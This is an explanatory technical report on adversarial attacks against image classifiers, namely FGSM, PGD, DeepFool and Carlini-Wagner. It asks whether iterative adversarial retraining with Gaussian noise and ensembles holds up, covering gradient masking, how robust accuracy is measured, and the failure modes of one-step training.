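# Does adversarial retraining with Gaussian noise and ensembles hold across gradient-based attacks?

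## The question, the terms and the four attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, mislabel a photograph by changing each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and stronger attacks have broken a good number of them.

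One defence combines three techniques. The defender retrains the model in rounds, each on a stored batch of adversarial examples made against an earlier version of the model (adversarial retraining). The defender also adds copies of the training images with random, normally distributed noise (Gaussian noise augmentation), and at test time combines several predictions into the final answer (a test-time ensemble). Similar combinations are used outside image recognition. For example, *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* combines adversarial training, Gaussian augmentation and smoothed labels in a system that detects network intrusions.

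The best-known statement of the method for images comes from Lin, Njilla and Xiong (2022), in *Secure machine learning against adversarial samples at test time*. They report that the method makes a model more robust to four attacks (FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool), while accuracy on the standard test set stays at about 99%. This report tests the broader claim these results suggest, that a model trained this way withstands gradient-based attacks in general, including attacks not used in its training.

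### Three senses of "generalise"

"The defence generalises to other attacks" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

In the most modest sense, only the attack algorithm changes. The attacker keeps the same measure of size and the same limit (say, no pixel value may move by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) but uses a different procedure to search for a harmful change. A model that survives a crude search may fail against a thorough search of the same set of images. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports a similar problem. It trained a CIFAR-10 network further on images from FGSM, a one-step attack, and tracked the network's robustness with both FGSM and its own, more accurate attack. The FGSM measurements overstated the benefit of the extra training and did not show a loss of robustness after the first pass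 through the data. The experiment measured the average distance to an error instead of applying a shared limit, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how large it is.

In a second sense, the defence carries over to another norm or another budget. A norm measures the size of a change, and a budget is the largest change the attacker may make. Altering either one alters the set of images the attacker may use, so a defence can hold in the first sense but fail in this one. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) notes that PGD, when it limits the largest change to any pixel value, is not claimed to add robustness to attacks such as Carlini-Wagner, which measure straight-line distance. Failing against those attacks doesn't contradict a defender's claims if the claims don't cover straight-line distance. But a paper that lists PGD and DeepFool side by side gives readers reason to expect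 robustness to both.

The most demanding sense of "hold" assumes an attacker who knows the defence, including the noise, the voting and any rule for rejecting suspicious inputs. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that some attack strategies worked on several defences but that no single strategy would have been enough for all of them, and concludes that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If that is right, four stock attacks from a software library cannot settle whether a defence holds in this sense, and someone has to tune an attack to that particular defence.

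### The classifier, its gradient and the size of a change

An image classifier takes an image x, a list of n pixel values, and returns a label. A neural network first computes the logits Z(x), one number per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability.

Training uses a loss J(x, y), a number that is large when the model gives little probability to the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image x to raise it. To do this, the attacker uses the input gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y), a list of n numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Computing this gradient takes little time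 with backpropagation, which is also used in training.

Write δ for the change, so that the altered image is x′ = x + δ. Two norms matter here.

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. Changing one value by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 in both norms. Changing a hundred values by 0.05 each also gives an L2 size of 0.5, but an L-infinity size of only 0.05. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which one is best.

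The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change, measured in a stated norm, that the attacker may make. Readers need both the norm and the pixel scale to interpret it. For example, a budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Older papers may use a different scale. Goodfellow and colleagues' budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is not a tenth of the brightness range, because they first preprocessed the images in a way that gave pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

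The budget is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change and what they want. Silva and Najafirad (2020) set out the usual distinctions in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and gradients. A black-box attacker has little or no such access and may only be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive, because the attacker may compute exact gradients for one network in an ensemble of five and ignore the other four.

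Three kinds of accuracy recur throughout the literature, though not always under these names:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.
- Worst-case accuracy is the share that survives every attack in a set, counted image by image. If one attack breaks three images out of ten and another breaks three different ones, the model scores 70% against each, but its worst-case accuracy is 40%.

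Every such figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed.

Most of the early work used two collections of small images, each with 10,000 test images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values per image. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values per image. MNIST is easier to defend. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that its pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read a digit after changes of 0.25. A network could in principle undo much of such a change by rounding each pixel to black or white. That would not work on the photographs in CIFAR-10, so success on MNIST alone is weak evidence that a defence will work on other images.

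### FGSM, BIM and PGD

Fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM, BIM and PGD, look for the most damaging change within a given perturbation budget. Minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, look for the smallest change that causes an error. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) make the same distinction in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* when they contrast DeepFool with the fixed budget of FGSM.

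A classifier for images of just two pixel values shows what each attack does. Let its score be

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b

where b is a constant. A positive score means class A and a negative score class B. Take an image of class A whose score is 1. The shortest straight-line route to an error runs at right angles to the boundary between the classes, and its length is the score divided by the L2 norm of the weights: 1/√(3² + 4²) = 1/5 = 0.2. In the L-infinity norm the attacker can lower both values by the same amount ε, which lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The smallest change that flips the label is therefore 1/7, about 0.143. These two numbers are the exact truth about this image, and an attack is good in so far as it finds them.

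The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only +1 or −1, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε, which uses the whole L-infinity budget. FGSM has one setting, ε, and no stopping rule. It computes one gradient, makes one move and ends, whether or not the label has changed. (A targeted version subtracts the sign of the gradient of the loss for the desired wrong label.) The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) prints the formula without the sign function, and anyone who copies that version will get a change of a quite different size, because it multiplies the raw gradient by ε.

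For the two-pixel image, the loss rises as the score falls, so both gradient signs are negative and FGSM lowers both pixel values by ε. At a budget of ε = 0.10, the score drops from 1 to 0.30, so the label stays correct and the attack fails. At 0.15, the score drops to −0.05 and the attack succeeds. The label changes at ε = 1/7, as expected.

Under an L-infinity limit, each pixel value can change by up to the limit regardless of the others. In a linear model each pixel contributes separately to the score, so the strongest attack changes every pixel by the full amount. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. On their model for telling 3s from 7s in MNIST, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a limit of 0.25. They hypothesized that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same quick step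 to work there too, and it largely did. At the same limit, a maxout network, a standard design of the day, misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, a limit of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and recomputes the gradient each time. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016):

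x₀′ = x,  xᵢ₊₁′ = Clip{ xᵢ′ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵢ′, y)) }

Clipping lowers any value above the original plus ε to that limit, raises any value below the original minus ε to that limit, and keeps the result within the valid range of 0 to 255 (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). BIM therefore searches the same set of images as FGSM with the same ε, however many steps it takes. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 out of 255 per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, slightly more than needed to reach the edge of the permitted region. They chose the rule by judgement, partly to save computing time, and it doesn't guarantee that the search has finished.

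Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same loop as BIM but usually starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the clean image. The evaluator often runs it from several such points and keeps the most damaging result. "Projected" refers to the return to the nearest permitted image after each step. For the L-infinity norm, this is the same clipping that BIM uses. In an L2 version, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks any change longer than ε. PGD stops after a fixed number of steps, or earlier if the evaluator only wants to know whether an error exists. A paper that reports PGD accuracy should also report the attack's main settings, which are the norm, the budget, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

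Silva and Najafirad define the attacker's problem as finding the change within the limit that maximises the loss. Nobody can solve this exactly at scale for a deep network. FGSM, BIM and PGD approximate the solution, in increasing order of effort, and each finds a loss no greater than the true maximum.

### Where many steps beat one

Taking more steps does not strengthen the attack on the two-pixel classifier. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so three BIM steps of 0.05 lower both values by 0.15 and reach the same corner as FGSM's single step. PGD with enough steps ends at that corner from any starting point. More steps can help only when the loss's curvature changes the gradient's signs somewhere within the budget.

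A bent score shows the difference. With δ₁ and δ₂ as the changes to the two values, let the score near the image be

s = 0.3 + 3δ₁ + 4·|δ₂ + 0.06|

The score at the clean image is 0.54, and the label is right. The slope in both directions is positive, so FGSM with a budget of 0.15 lowers both values by 0.15. That is the best possible change to the first value but too large a change to the second, because the score falls only until δ₂ = −0.06 and then rises. FGSM ends at 0.21, where the label is still right, so the attack fails. BIM with steps of 0.05 reaches scores of 0.19 and 0.16 after its first two steps. By then the slope for the second value has changed sign, so the third step raises that value again, and the score drops to −0.11, which flips the label. BIM therefore finds an adversarial example that FGSM missed with the same budget.

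Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind in this literature, compute functions made of flat pieces joined at bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM counterpart did not lie on the same flat piece, and that the networks bent significantly more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper treats this as a refutation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

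That may go too far. Carlini and Wagner drew a straight line from each of 1,000 images to an adversarial example and found that the logit of the target class changed almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a curve with many small bends can still be nearly straight overall. Together they fit the results seen in practice, where one-step attacks often work on an undefended network and attacks with many steps work more often.

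Carlini and Wagner also compared FGSM with its iterative version, using each to produce a randomly chosen wrong label with no limit on the budget. FGSM succeeded on 42% of the MNIST images and 51% of the CIFAR-10 images, while the iterative version succeeded on all of them. A larger budget does not fix this because the single step overshoots. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that on some datasets FGSM never reached an error rate of 100%, even with a very large ε.

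### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

DeepFool repeatedly pretends that the classifier is linear and solves the linear problem exactly. With two classes and a score f, each step is

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

which is the shortest move to the place where the straight-line approximation of f equals zero. The algorithm adds rᵢ to the image, computes a new approximation there and repeats. With more than two classes it does the following at each step:

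1. For every class k other than the original one, compute the gap between the output for k and the output for the original class, and the gradient of that gap.
2. Divide the size of each gap by the L2 norm of its gradient. The result estimates the distance to the boundary with class k.
3. Move straight to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. Stop as soon as the label changes.

The last step tends to end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1 + η, with η = 0.02, to push the image across. They report that the algorithm typically needs fewer than three steps. They also say that it is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

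For the two-pixel image, the first step of −(1/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.12, −0.16) reaches the boundary exactly and has length 0.2. The 2% overshoot increases the length to 0.204 and brings the score to −0.02. An L-infinity version of DeepFool divides by the sum of the absolute gradient entries instead and changes every value by the same amount, here 1/7, but the L2 version is more common. DeepFool is untargeted, so it moves toward the nearest wrong class. Lin and colleagues describe its aim in a figure caption as "targeted misclassification", but the original algorithm does not work that way.

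The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the search as an ordinary optimisation problem. Carlini and Wagner published versions for three norms, and the L2 version is the one that most evaluations run. For a target class t it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′),  where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second term is positive while another class has a higher logit than the target class and, with κ = 0, falls to zero once the target's logit is at least as high as every other. A larger κ makes the attack seek a more confident misclassification. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. To keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, the attack writes x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value, instead of searching over the image directly.

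For the two-pixel image, the attack minimises t² + c · max(1 − 5t, 0), where t is now the length of a move straight towards the boundary. As long as the score is positive, the best length is 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the attack settles at a length of 0.1 and a score of 0.5, and fails because the objective gives more weight to keeping the change small than to causing an error. With c = 0.08, it reaches a length of exactly 0.2, where DeepFool also aims. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it.

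Their choice of logits over cross-entropy matters. They compared seven versions of the second term and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy. Cross-entropy does poorly because of the softmax. Near a clean image, the model is so confident that the gradient of the probability is tiny, while close to the decision boundary the gradient is large. In their measurements it grew from about 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹, and no single c can balance the two terms over that range.

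All this takes computing time. In that comparison, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of search for c, each with 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, instead uses gradient descent with a line search, stops at a maximum number of iterations and abandons the search if c exceeds an upper limit. If any of these settings is low, an attack labelled "Carlini-Wagner" can be weak. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, for example, adversarial training seemed to help a network with binary weights considerably on MNIST when the attack ran for 10 to 100 iterations. At 1,000 iterations, the number that Carlini and Wagner recommend, the benefit was within random error.

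With generous settings, Carlini and Wagner's attack finds much smaller changes than DeepFool. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, they report an average L2 change of 0.17 when the attack may choose the easiest wrong class, against 0.85 for DeepFool. On MNIST the figures are 1.36 and 2.11. Changes of this size are hard to see. Lin and colleagues show a handwritten 5 that their model reads as a 3 after the attack, although a person cannot tell the two images apart. Both algorithms look for the smallest change that causes an error, but on a real network DeepFool can return one much larger than necessary, so distances measured with it are likely to make a defence look stronger than it is.

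The changes that the attacks make to the two-pixel image have these sizes in both norms:

| Attack | Change to (x₁, x₂) | L2 size | L-infinity size | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 0.10 | (−0.10, −0.10) | 0.141 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| FGSM, BIM or PGD, budget 0.15 | (−0.15, −0.15) | 0.212 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| DeepFool (L2), with overshoot | (−0.122, −0.163) | 0.204 | 0.163 | −0.02 |
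| Carlini-Wagner (L2), c = 0.08 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.200 | 0.16 | 0 (on the boundary) |

### Four attacks that share one source of information

FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner all use the model's gradient at the current image to determine how to change it, so their results are not independent evidence of a model's robustness. If the gradient is useless, several of these attacks can fail together even though the same adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

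The two-pixel classifier also shows this if its whole score is multiplied by 100. Every image keeps its label, and the distance to the boundary is still 100/500 = 0.2, so the classifier is as fragile as before. But the score of the image is now 100, and the probability of class A is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so FGSM and BIM leave the image unchanged at any budget, and PGD nearly always stays at its random starting point. A careless evaluator would record a perfect defence, but an attack that works on the score instead of the probability still finds the error at 0.2.

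Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one. In early evaluations, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in a normal network and 482 in a distilled one, and that the gradient of the final output had become zero almost everywhere. FGSM, DeepFool and an older optimisation attack all failed for that reason. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the logits, which do not saturate in this way, and it succeeded on every image.

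The episode shows the value of including Carlini-Wagner in the list, but that attack is not an independent check in general. It also uses gradients, and a defence that spoils the gradient of the logits can stop it. The way to repair a blocked attack is not always obvious either. When Carlini and Wagner shrank the logits back to their normal size before running FGSM, FGSM still failed on distilled networks, and they could not explain why.

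FGSM, BIM and PGD overlap more directly. One PGD step of size ε from the clean image is FGSM, and BIM is PGD without the random start. For a single norm and budget, a careful PGD run usually finds whatever the other two could find. Passing all three is therefore closer to one test than to three as evidence that a defence generalises in the first sense.

### Accuracy under DeepFool needs a cut-off

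Robust accuracy suits fixed-budget attacks. The evaluator sets ε, runs the attack and counts the images that the model still classifies correctly. The same count is uninformative on its own for a minimum-norm attack. DeepFool continues until the label changes, so running it to completion reduces any model's accuracy to zero. Carlini and Wagner similarly count a success "no matter how much change was required".

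An accuracy of 80% under DeepFool could have several explanations. The evaluator may have discarded every change above some limit, which is sensible if the limit is stated. The run may have reached its maximum number of steps, or the gradients may have failed. The evaluator may also have made the images against a different model, such as one from an earlier round of the same training, and then measured how many of them also fooled the new one. Only the first case is robust accuracy in the proper sense, but a reader cannot tell from the percentage alone which case applies.

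The remedy takes almost no extra work. The evaluator records the size of the smallest change found for each test image and assigns a distance of zero to images the model already misclassified. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is then the share of images whose distance is greater than ε. The two-pixel image counts as robust at an L2 budget of 0.1 and as broken at 0.25. One run gives robust accuracy at every budget, which a fixed-budget attack cannot do.

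The cut-off has to use the norm that the attack minimised. DeepFool minimised a different norm from L-infinity, and its point in the table above has an L-infinity size of 0.163. An evaluator who applied an L-infinity cut-off of 0.15 would therefore count the image as having survived, although FGSM breaks the same image at 0.15.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting the average size of the change relative to the size of the image, instead of accuracy under attack. For one CIFAR-10 network, this average was 0.023. Zantedeschi and colleagues also argue that accuracy alone is not a sufficient score. An average distance is a valid measure, but it can hide that half the test images are easy to attack. Two images at distances of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as two images at 0.5, yet at a budget of 0.3 the first pair gives a robust accuracy of 50% and the second pair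 100%.

Distances can also differ when success rates are the same. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 100% of the time against both normal and distilled networks, but distillation raised the average L2 change needed to reach a random wrong label from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner judged the gain marginal.

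## Building the model by repeated adversarial retraining

A defender can make a model more robust by adding adversarial images to its training set. Doing this once is not enough, because the retrained model has weak points of its own and an attacker can search for those. Lin, Njilla and Xiong therefore repeat the process in *Secure machine learning against adversarial samples at test time*. Their loop has five steps:

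1. Train a model on the clean images and on copies with Gaussian noise, which are meant to help it generalise.
2. Run several attacks against the current model and store the adversarial images they produce.
3. Give each stored image a soft label, which spreads the probability over more than one class, including an extra "adversary" class.
4. Add the stored images to the training set and retrain the model.
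5. Measure the model's robustness. Stop if it has reached the target or if the loop has reached its limit of rounds. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Step 2 usually takes most of the computing time, so Lin and colleagues also built a parallel version. Several processors generate adversarial images continuously while retraining runs separately, and they switch to each new model when it is ready. These processors can be GPUs, which compute more efficiently, or CPUs, which can store more images. The parallel version reduces waiting time, but in each round the processors attack a model that is already out of date.

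### Soft labels and the adversary class

Most classifiers learn from one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. With such a label, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. For a soft label q, the loss is

J(x, q) = −Σₖ qₖ · log pₖ

where pₖ is the model's probability for class k. This loss is smallest when p equals q, so the model gains nothing by becoming more certain than the label.

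MNIST has ten digits, so a model with an adversary class has eleven outputs. The simplest soft label for an adversarial image of digit y splits the probability in two:

q(y) = 1 − α,  q(adversary) = α,  and 0 for every other digit

For MNIST, the method sets α to 0.44 or 0.54 and a separate tolerance to 0.1 or 0.0265, depending on the attack. In a two-way split between the true digit and "adversary", an α below one half trains the model to rank the digit first, and an α above one half trains it to rank "adversary" first. Both margins are small. At α = 0.44, the loss is lowest when the digit's logit exceeds the adversary logit by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. At α = 0.54, the adversary logit should be higher by about 0.16. Anyone who applies the method to other images or attacks has to choose these values again.

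Soft labels are reasonable here because if an attack has moved an image exactly onto the boundary between two classes, a good classifier should give each a probability of about one half, and a one-hot label trains it to do otherwise. But a fixed α treats an image that has barely moved the same as one that has moved a long way. The two-way label also sets the nine wrong digits to zero, so it does not limit the model's certainty that the image is not one of them.

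The adversary class also complicates testing. An untargeted attack such as FGSM only tries to make the true digit less likely. It can do that by raising the probability of "adversary", but if the system rejects such images, the attack fails. An attacker who knows about the extra class would aim for a particular wrong digit and require its logit to exceed those of both the true digit and the adversary class. A defence can therefore look strong against the untargeted attack and still fail against the targeted one. The evaluator also has to specify what happens when "adversary" ranks first on a clean image, because a system that rejects many clean images is of little use even if it is rarely fooled.

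### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard method for comparison is the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues (2017), which makes new adversarial examples against the current model at every training step. Bhat, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, write its objective as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. With θ for the model's weights and E for the average over the training data, it is

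min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner part looks for the permitted change to an image that most increases the loss, as an attacker would, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss small even under that change. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the altered images.

One round of the retraining loop has a different objective. In round t it is roughly

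min over θ of E[ J(x, y; θ) + J(x + z, y; θ) + Σₐ J(x + δₐ, qₐ; θ) ],  with each δₐ made against θₜ₋₁

Here z is Gaussian noise, a runs over the attacks and θₜ₋₁ is the weights from the previous round. Each term could have its own coefficient. Unlike δ in adversarial training, which depends on the weights being trained, δₐ stays fixed throughout the round. Training within a round is therefore ordinary classification on a larger set of images, and the objective does not penalise new weaknesses elsewhere.

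Danskin's theorem justifies the min-max method. If δ is the worst permitted change to an image x for the current weights, then the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. A training step on that image therefore reduces the worst-case loss. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that PGD finds only local maxima, so the theorem applies approximately at best. For a stored image, the approximation gets worse as training goes on, because the change was computed for earlier weights.

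### What stored examples lose

The two-pixel classifier shows how a model can learn a stored batch without becoming more robust. With weights of (3, 4), lowering both values by 0.15 took the image's score from 1 to −0.05. Suppose retraining changes the weights to (3, −4) and adjusts b so that the clean image still scores 1. The stored image now scores 1 − 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.15, so the model classifies it correctly, and with more confidence than the clean image. But an attacker who computes the new gradient can lower the first value and raise the second by 0.15, which brings the clean image's score back to −0.05. Retraining raised accuracy on the stored image from 0% to 100% but did not change the clean image's distance to an error.

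Bhat and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. They placed each new batch of adversarial images in a queue, so that the model trained on it only after a fixed number of further weight updates, a delay they call staleness. Robust accuracy on the test set stayed at about 90% with delays of up to 32 updates but dropped to about 5% with longer delays. The network trained with a delay of 64 did well on the old images in its queue but much worse on images made against its current weights.

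In that network's adversarial images, the changed pixels looked almost random without a delay. With a delay of 64, they formed a line segment that moved across the image and back. Bhat and colleagues compare this to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which one player sees the other's moves late, so each side keeps responding to a strategy the other has already dropped, and both keep cycling. The cycle ended in one case, when they trained the network for 300,000 updates instead of 60,000. About halfway through, for reasons they don't know, its accuracy on fresh adversarial images rose suddenly and then stayed close to its accuracy on old ones.

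A delay of 32 updates is short. With 55,000 training images in batches of 128, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes about 430 updates. If a defender stores a set of adversarial images and trains on it for three epochs, the images are up to 1,290 updates old by the end of the round. In the parallel version, if the processors make images during one round and the model trains on them in the next, the images are already a full round old when training first uses them.

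Still, the retraining loop may not end up at 5%. In the queue experiment, every batch was equally old and the model saw it once, whereas in the loop the images are new at the start of each round and age during it, and clean images are always present. If the defender also keeps images from earlier rounds, a model that returns to an old weakness will have a higher loss, which should make cycling harder. Bhat and colleagues' parallel system suggests that the pattern of delay matters. It saved new generator weights only once every 100 updates, so some images must have been well over 32 updates old, yet the finished model reached about 90%. The queue experiment does show that a high score on stored images proves very little, and that a defender should keep rounds short.

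### One-step or many-step attacks

The defender must also choose how thoroughly to search for each adversarial image. A convenient unit for the computation this takes is the gradient pass, which is one run forward and one run backward through the network for one image. Ordinary training needs one pass per image per epoch, and an attack with k gradient steps adds k passes.

For example, with 1,000 training images and 30 epochs in total, the retraining loop runs ten rounds of three epochs and makes one set of adversarial images per round. To keep the comparison simple, the pass counts below leave out the clean and noisy copies in the loop, which would add 30,000 passes each.

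| Method | Passes to make images | Passes to train | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Fresh FGSM images | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Fresh PGD images, 8 steps | 240,000 | 30,000 | 270,000 |
| Fresh PGD images, 40 steps | 1,200,000 | 30,000 | 1,230,000 |
| Stored PGD images, 40 steps | 400,000 | 30,000 | 430,000 |

Storing the images cuts the computation for the 40-step attack by almost two thirds, since the model trains on each image three times. But generating fresh images with an 8-step attack takes even less computation, and those images are made against the current model. On MNIST, eight steps seem to be enough. Bhat and colleagues trained networks with 1, 4, 8 and 128 PGD steps, and the 8-step network withstood a 128-step attack that was not used in its training. Its clean accuracy was about 98% and its robust accuracy between 89% and 91%, much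 the same as for the 128-step network. This is evidence that robustness can carry over to a more thorough search within the same norm and budget, but it comes from a small network on an easy dataset, and harder images may need more steps.

The networks trained with one or four steps behaved very differently. Bhat and colleagues attacked each network directly with the attack used in its training. They then ran the same attack on each of the other three networks and tested whether the resulting images also fooled the first one. The figures are the accuracy that remained:

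| Steps in training | Direct attack | Images made on the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.55% | 27.16% to 48.63% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 54.18% to 60.31% |
| 8 | 93.88% | 94.26% to 97.27% |
| 128 | 91.70% | 93.92% to 96.69% |

An attack using a network's own gradients should work at least as well as one using another network's. Against the one-step and four-step networks, attacks using another network's gradients worked better, so these networks' own gradients must be misleading. The four-step network's accuracy also shows a problem without comparison to a second network. It was almost 100% under attack, while clean accuracy was about 98%. Adversarial images should be harder to classify than clean ones, so a score above clean accuracy means something is wrong with the attack.

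Label leaking can produce such a score. The attacker uses the correct label to compute the change, and a one-step change is so simple and regular that the model can learn to infer the label from it. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019) treats label leaking and gradient masking as frequent results of one-step training. To counter them, it aims each attack at the wrong class that the model most easily confuses with the correct one and starts from a random point near the image.

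### A random step before the attack

Tramèr and colleagues (2018) studied how training a model on one-step attacks can hide its weaknesses. The loss can develop small bends near each training image, so the gradient there points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. Their attack, R+FGSM, takes a small random step away from these bends, then uses the rest of the perturbation budget for an FGSM step.

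An image with a single pixel value shows why a random step before FGSM can help. Let δ be the change to that value, and let the attacker's budget be 0.3. The score is 0.5 at the clean image. As δ increases, the score rises at a rate of 2 within 0.05 of the clean value and falls at a rate of 4 everywhere else. Because the slope is positive at the clean image, FGSM lowers the value to δ = −0.3, but the score there is 1.4, further from misclassification than before. If the attacker first takes a random step to δ = 0.1, where the slope is −4, an FGSM step with the remaining 0.2 ends at δ = 0.3, where the score is −0.4 and the label is wrong. A random step to δ = −0.1 would have failed, because the FGSM step would then end at δ = 0.1, where the score is 0.4. Evaluators therefore run such attacks from several random starting points.

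A similar random step can improve training, and *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier, 2020) reviews attempts to use one. Training on R+FGSM gave only a little robustness to many-step attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) then started the FGSM step from a random point anywhere within the budget, which produced models nearly as robust as those trained with PGD and took much less computation. But the method works only with certain step sizes, and its success depends on the network's design.

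The step size matters partly because it determines which images the model trains on. Plain FGSM produces only images at the corners of the permitted region. If the attack starts at a random point and takes a step of 1.2ε, clipping returns about 60% of the values to the edge and leaves the other 40% inside. With a step of 2.5ε, every value ends at the edge wherever it started. Bhat and colleagues used a random start and set the step size to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. By that formula, their one-step network trained only on corner images, which may partly explain why it did so badly. Their result therefore counts against one-step training with a step of 2.5ε but does not rule out a shorter step.

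### Catastrophic overfitting

Even with a good step size, one-step training can fail suddenly. The model's accuracy against PGD rises and then collapses, sometimes to almost nothing, while its accuracy against the one-step attack stays high or improves. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The model learns to make the one-step attack miss harmful changes to the input instead of learning to resist them. A defender who tracks only the training loss or FGSM accuracy will not notice the failure.

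Wong and colleagues addressed this by running PGD on some images during training and stopping when accuracy fell. The check takes little compute. In the example with 1,000 training images, a 10-step PGD attack on 100 held-out images takes 1,000 gradient passes. Repeating it after each of the 30 epochs takes 30,000 passes, which is half as many as one-step training and about a ninth as many as 8-step training.

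PGD may not catch every failure, however. Schwinn and colleagues found that models trained with the random-start method often had strong robustness against gradient-based attacks but none against SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope of the loss by comparing the model's outputs on randomly altered copies of an image. A model with this fault could pass all four attacks on Lin and colleagues' list. Adversarial images made on a separately trained network offer another check, but Schwinn and colleagues prefer gradient-free attacks because those images are not guaranteed to fool the model being tested.

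Schwinn and colleagues' own training method adds uniform random noise of up to ε to each image and then takes an FGSM step of size ε. Some pixel values therefore change by as much as 2ε, which makes the training images more varied. They warn that such large changes could alter what a person sees in the image, and they use the method only for training. They found that the method reliably prevented gradient masking only when they also added noise inside the model.

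### One attack or several

Lin and colleagues generate training images with several attacks rather than relying on one. FGSM images add little to those from a careful PGD run. An attack that uses a different norm can add more, but the model then has to resist two different sets of changes, and training on one does not guarantee robustness to the other.

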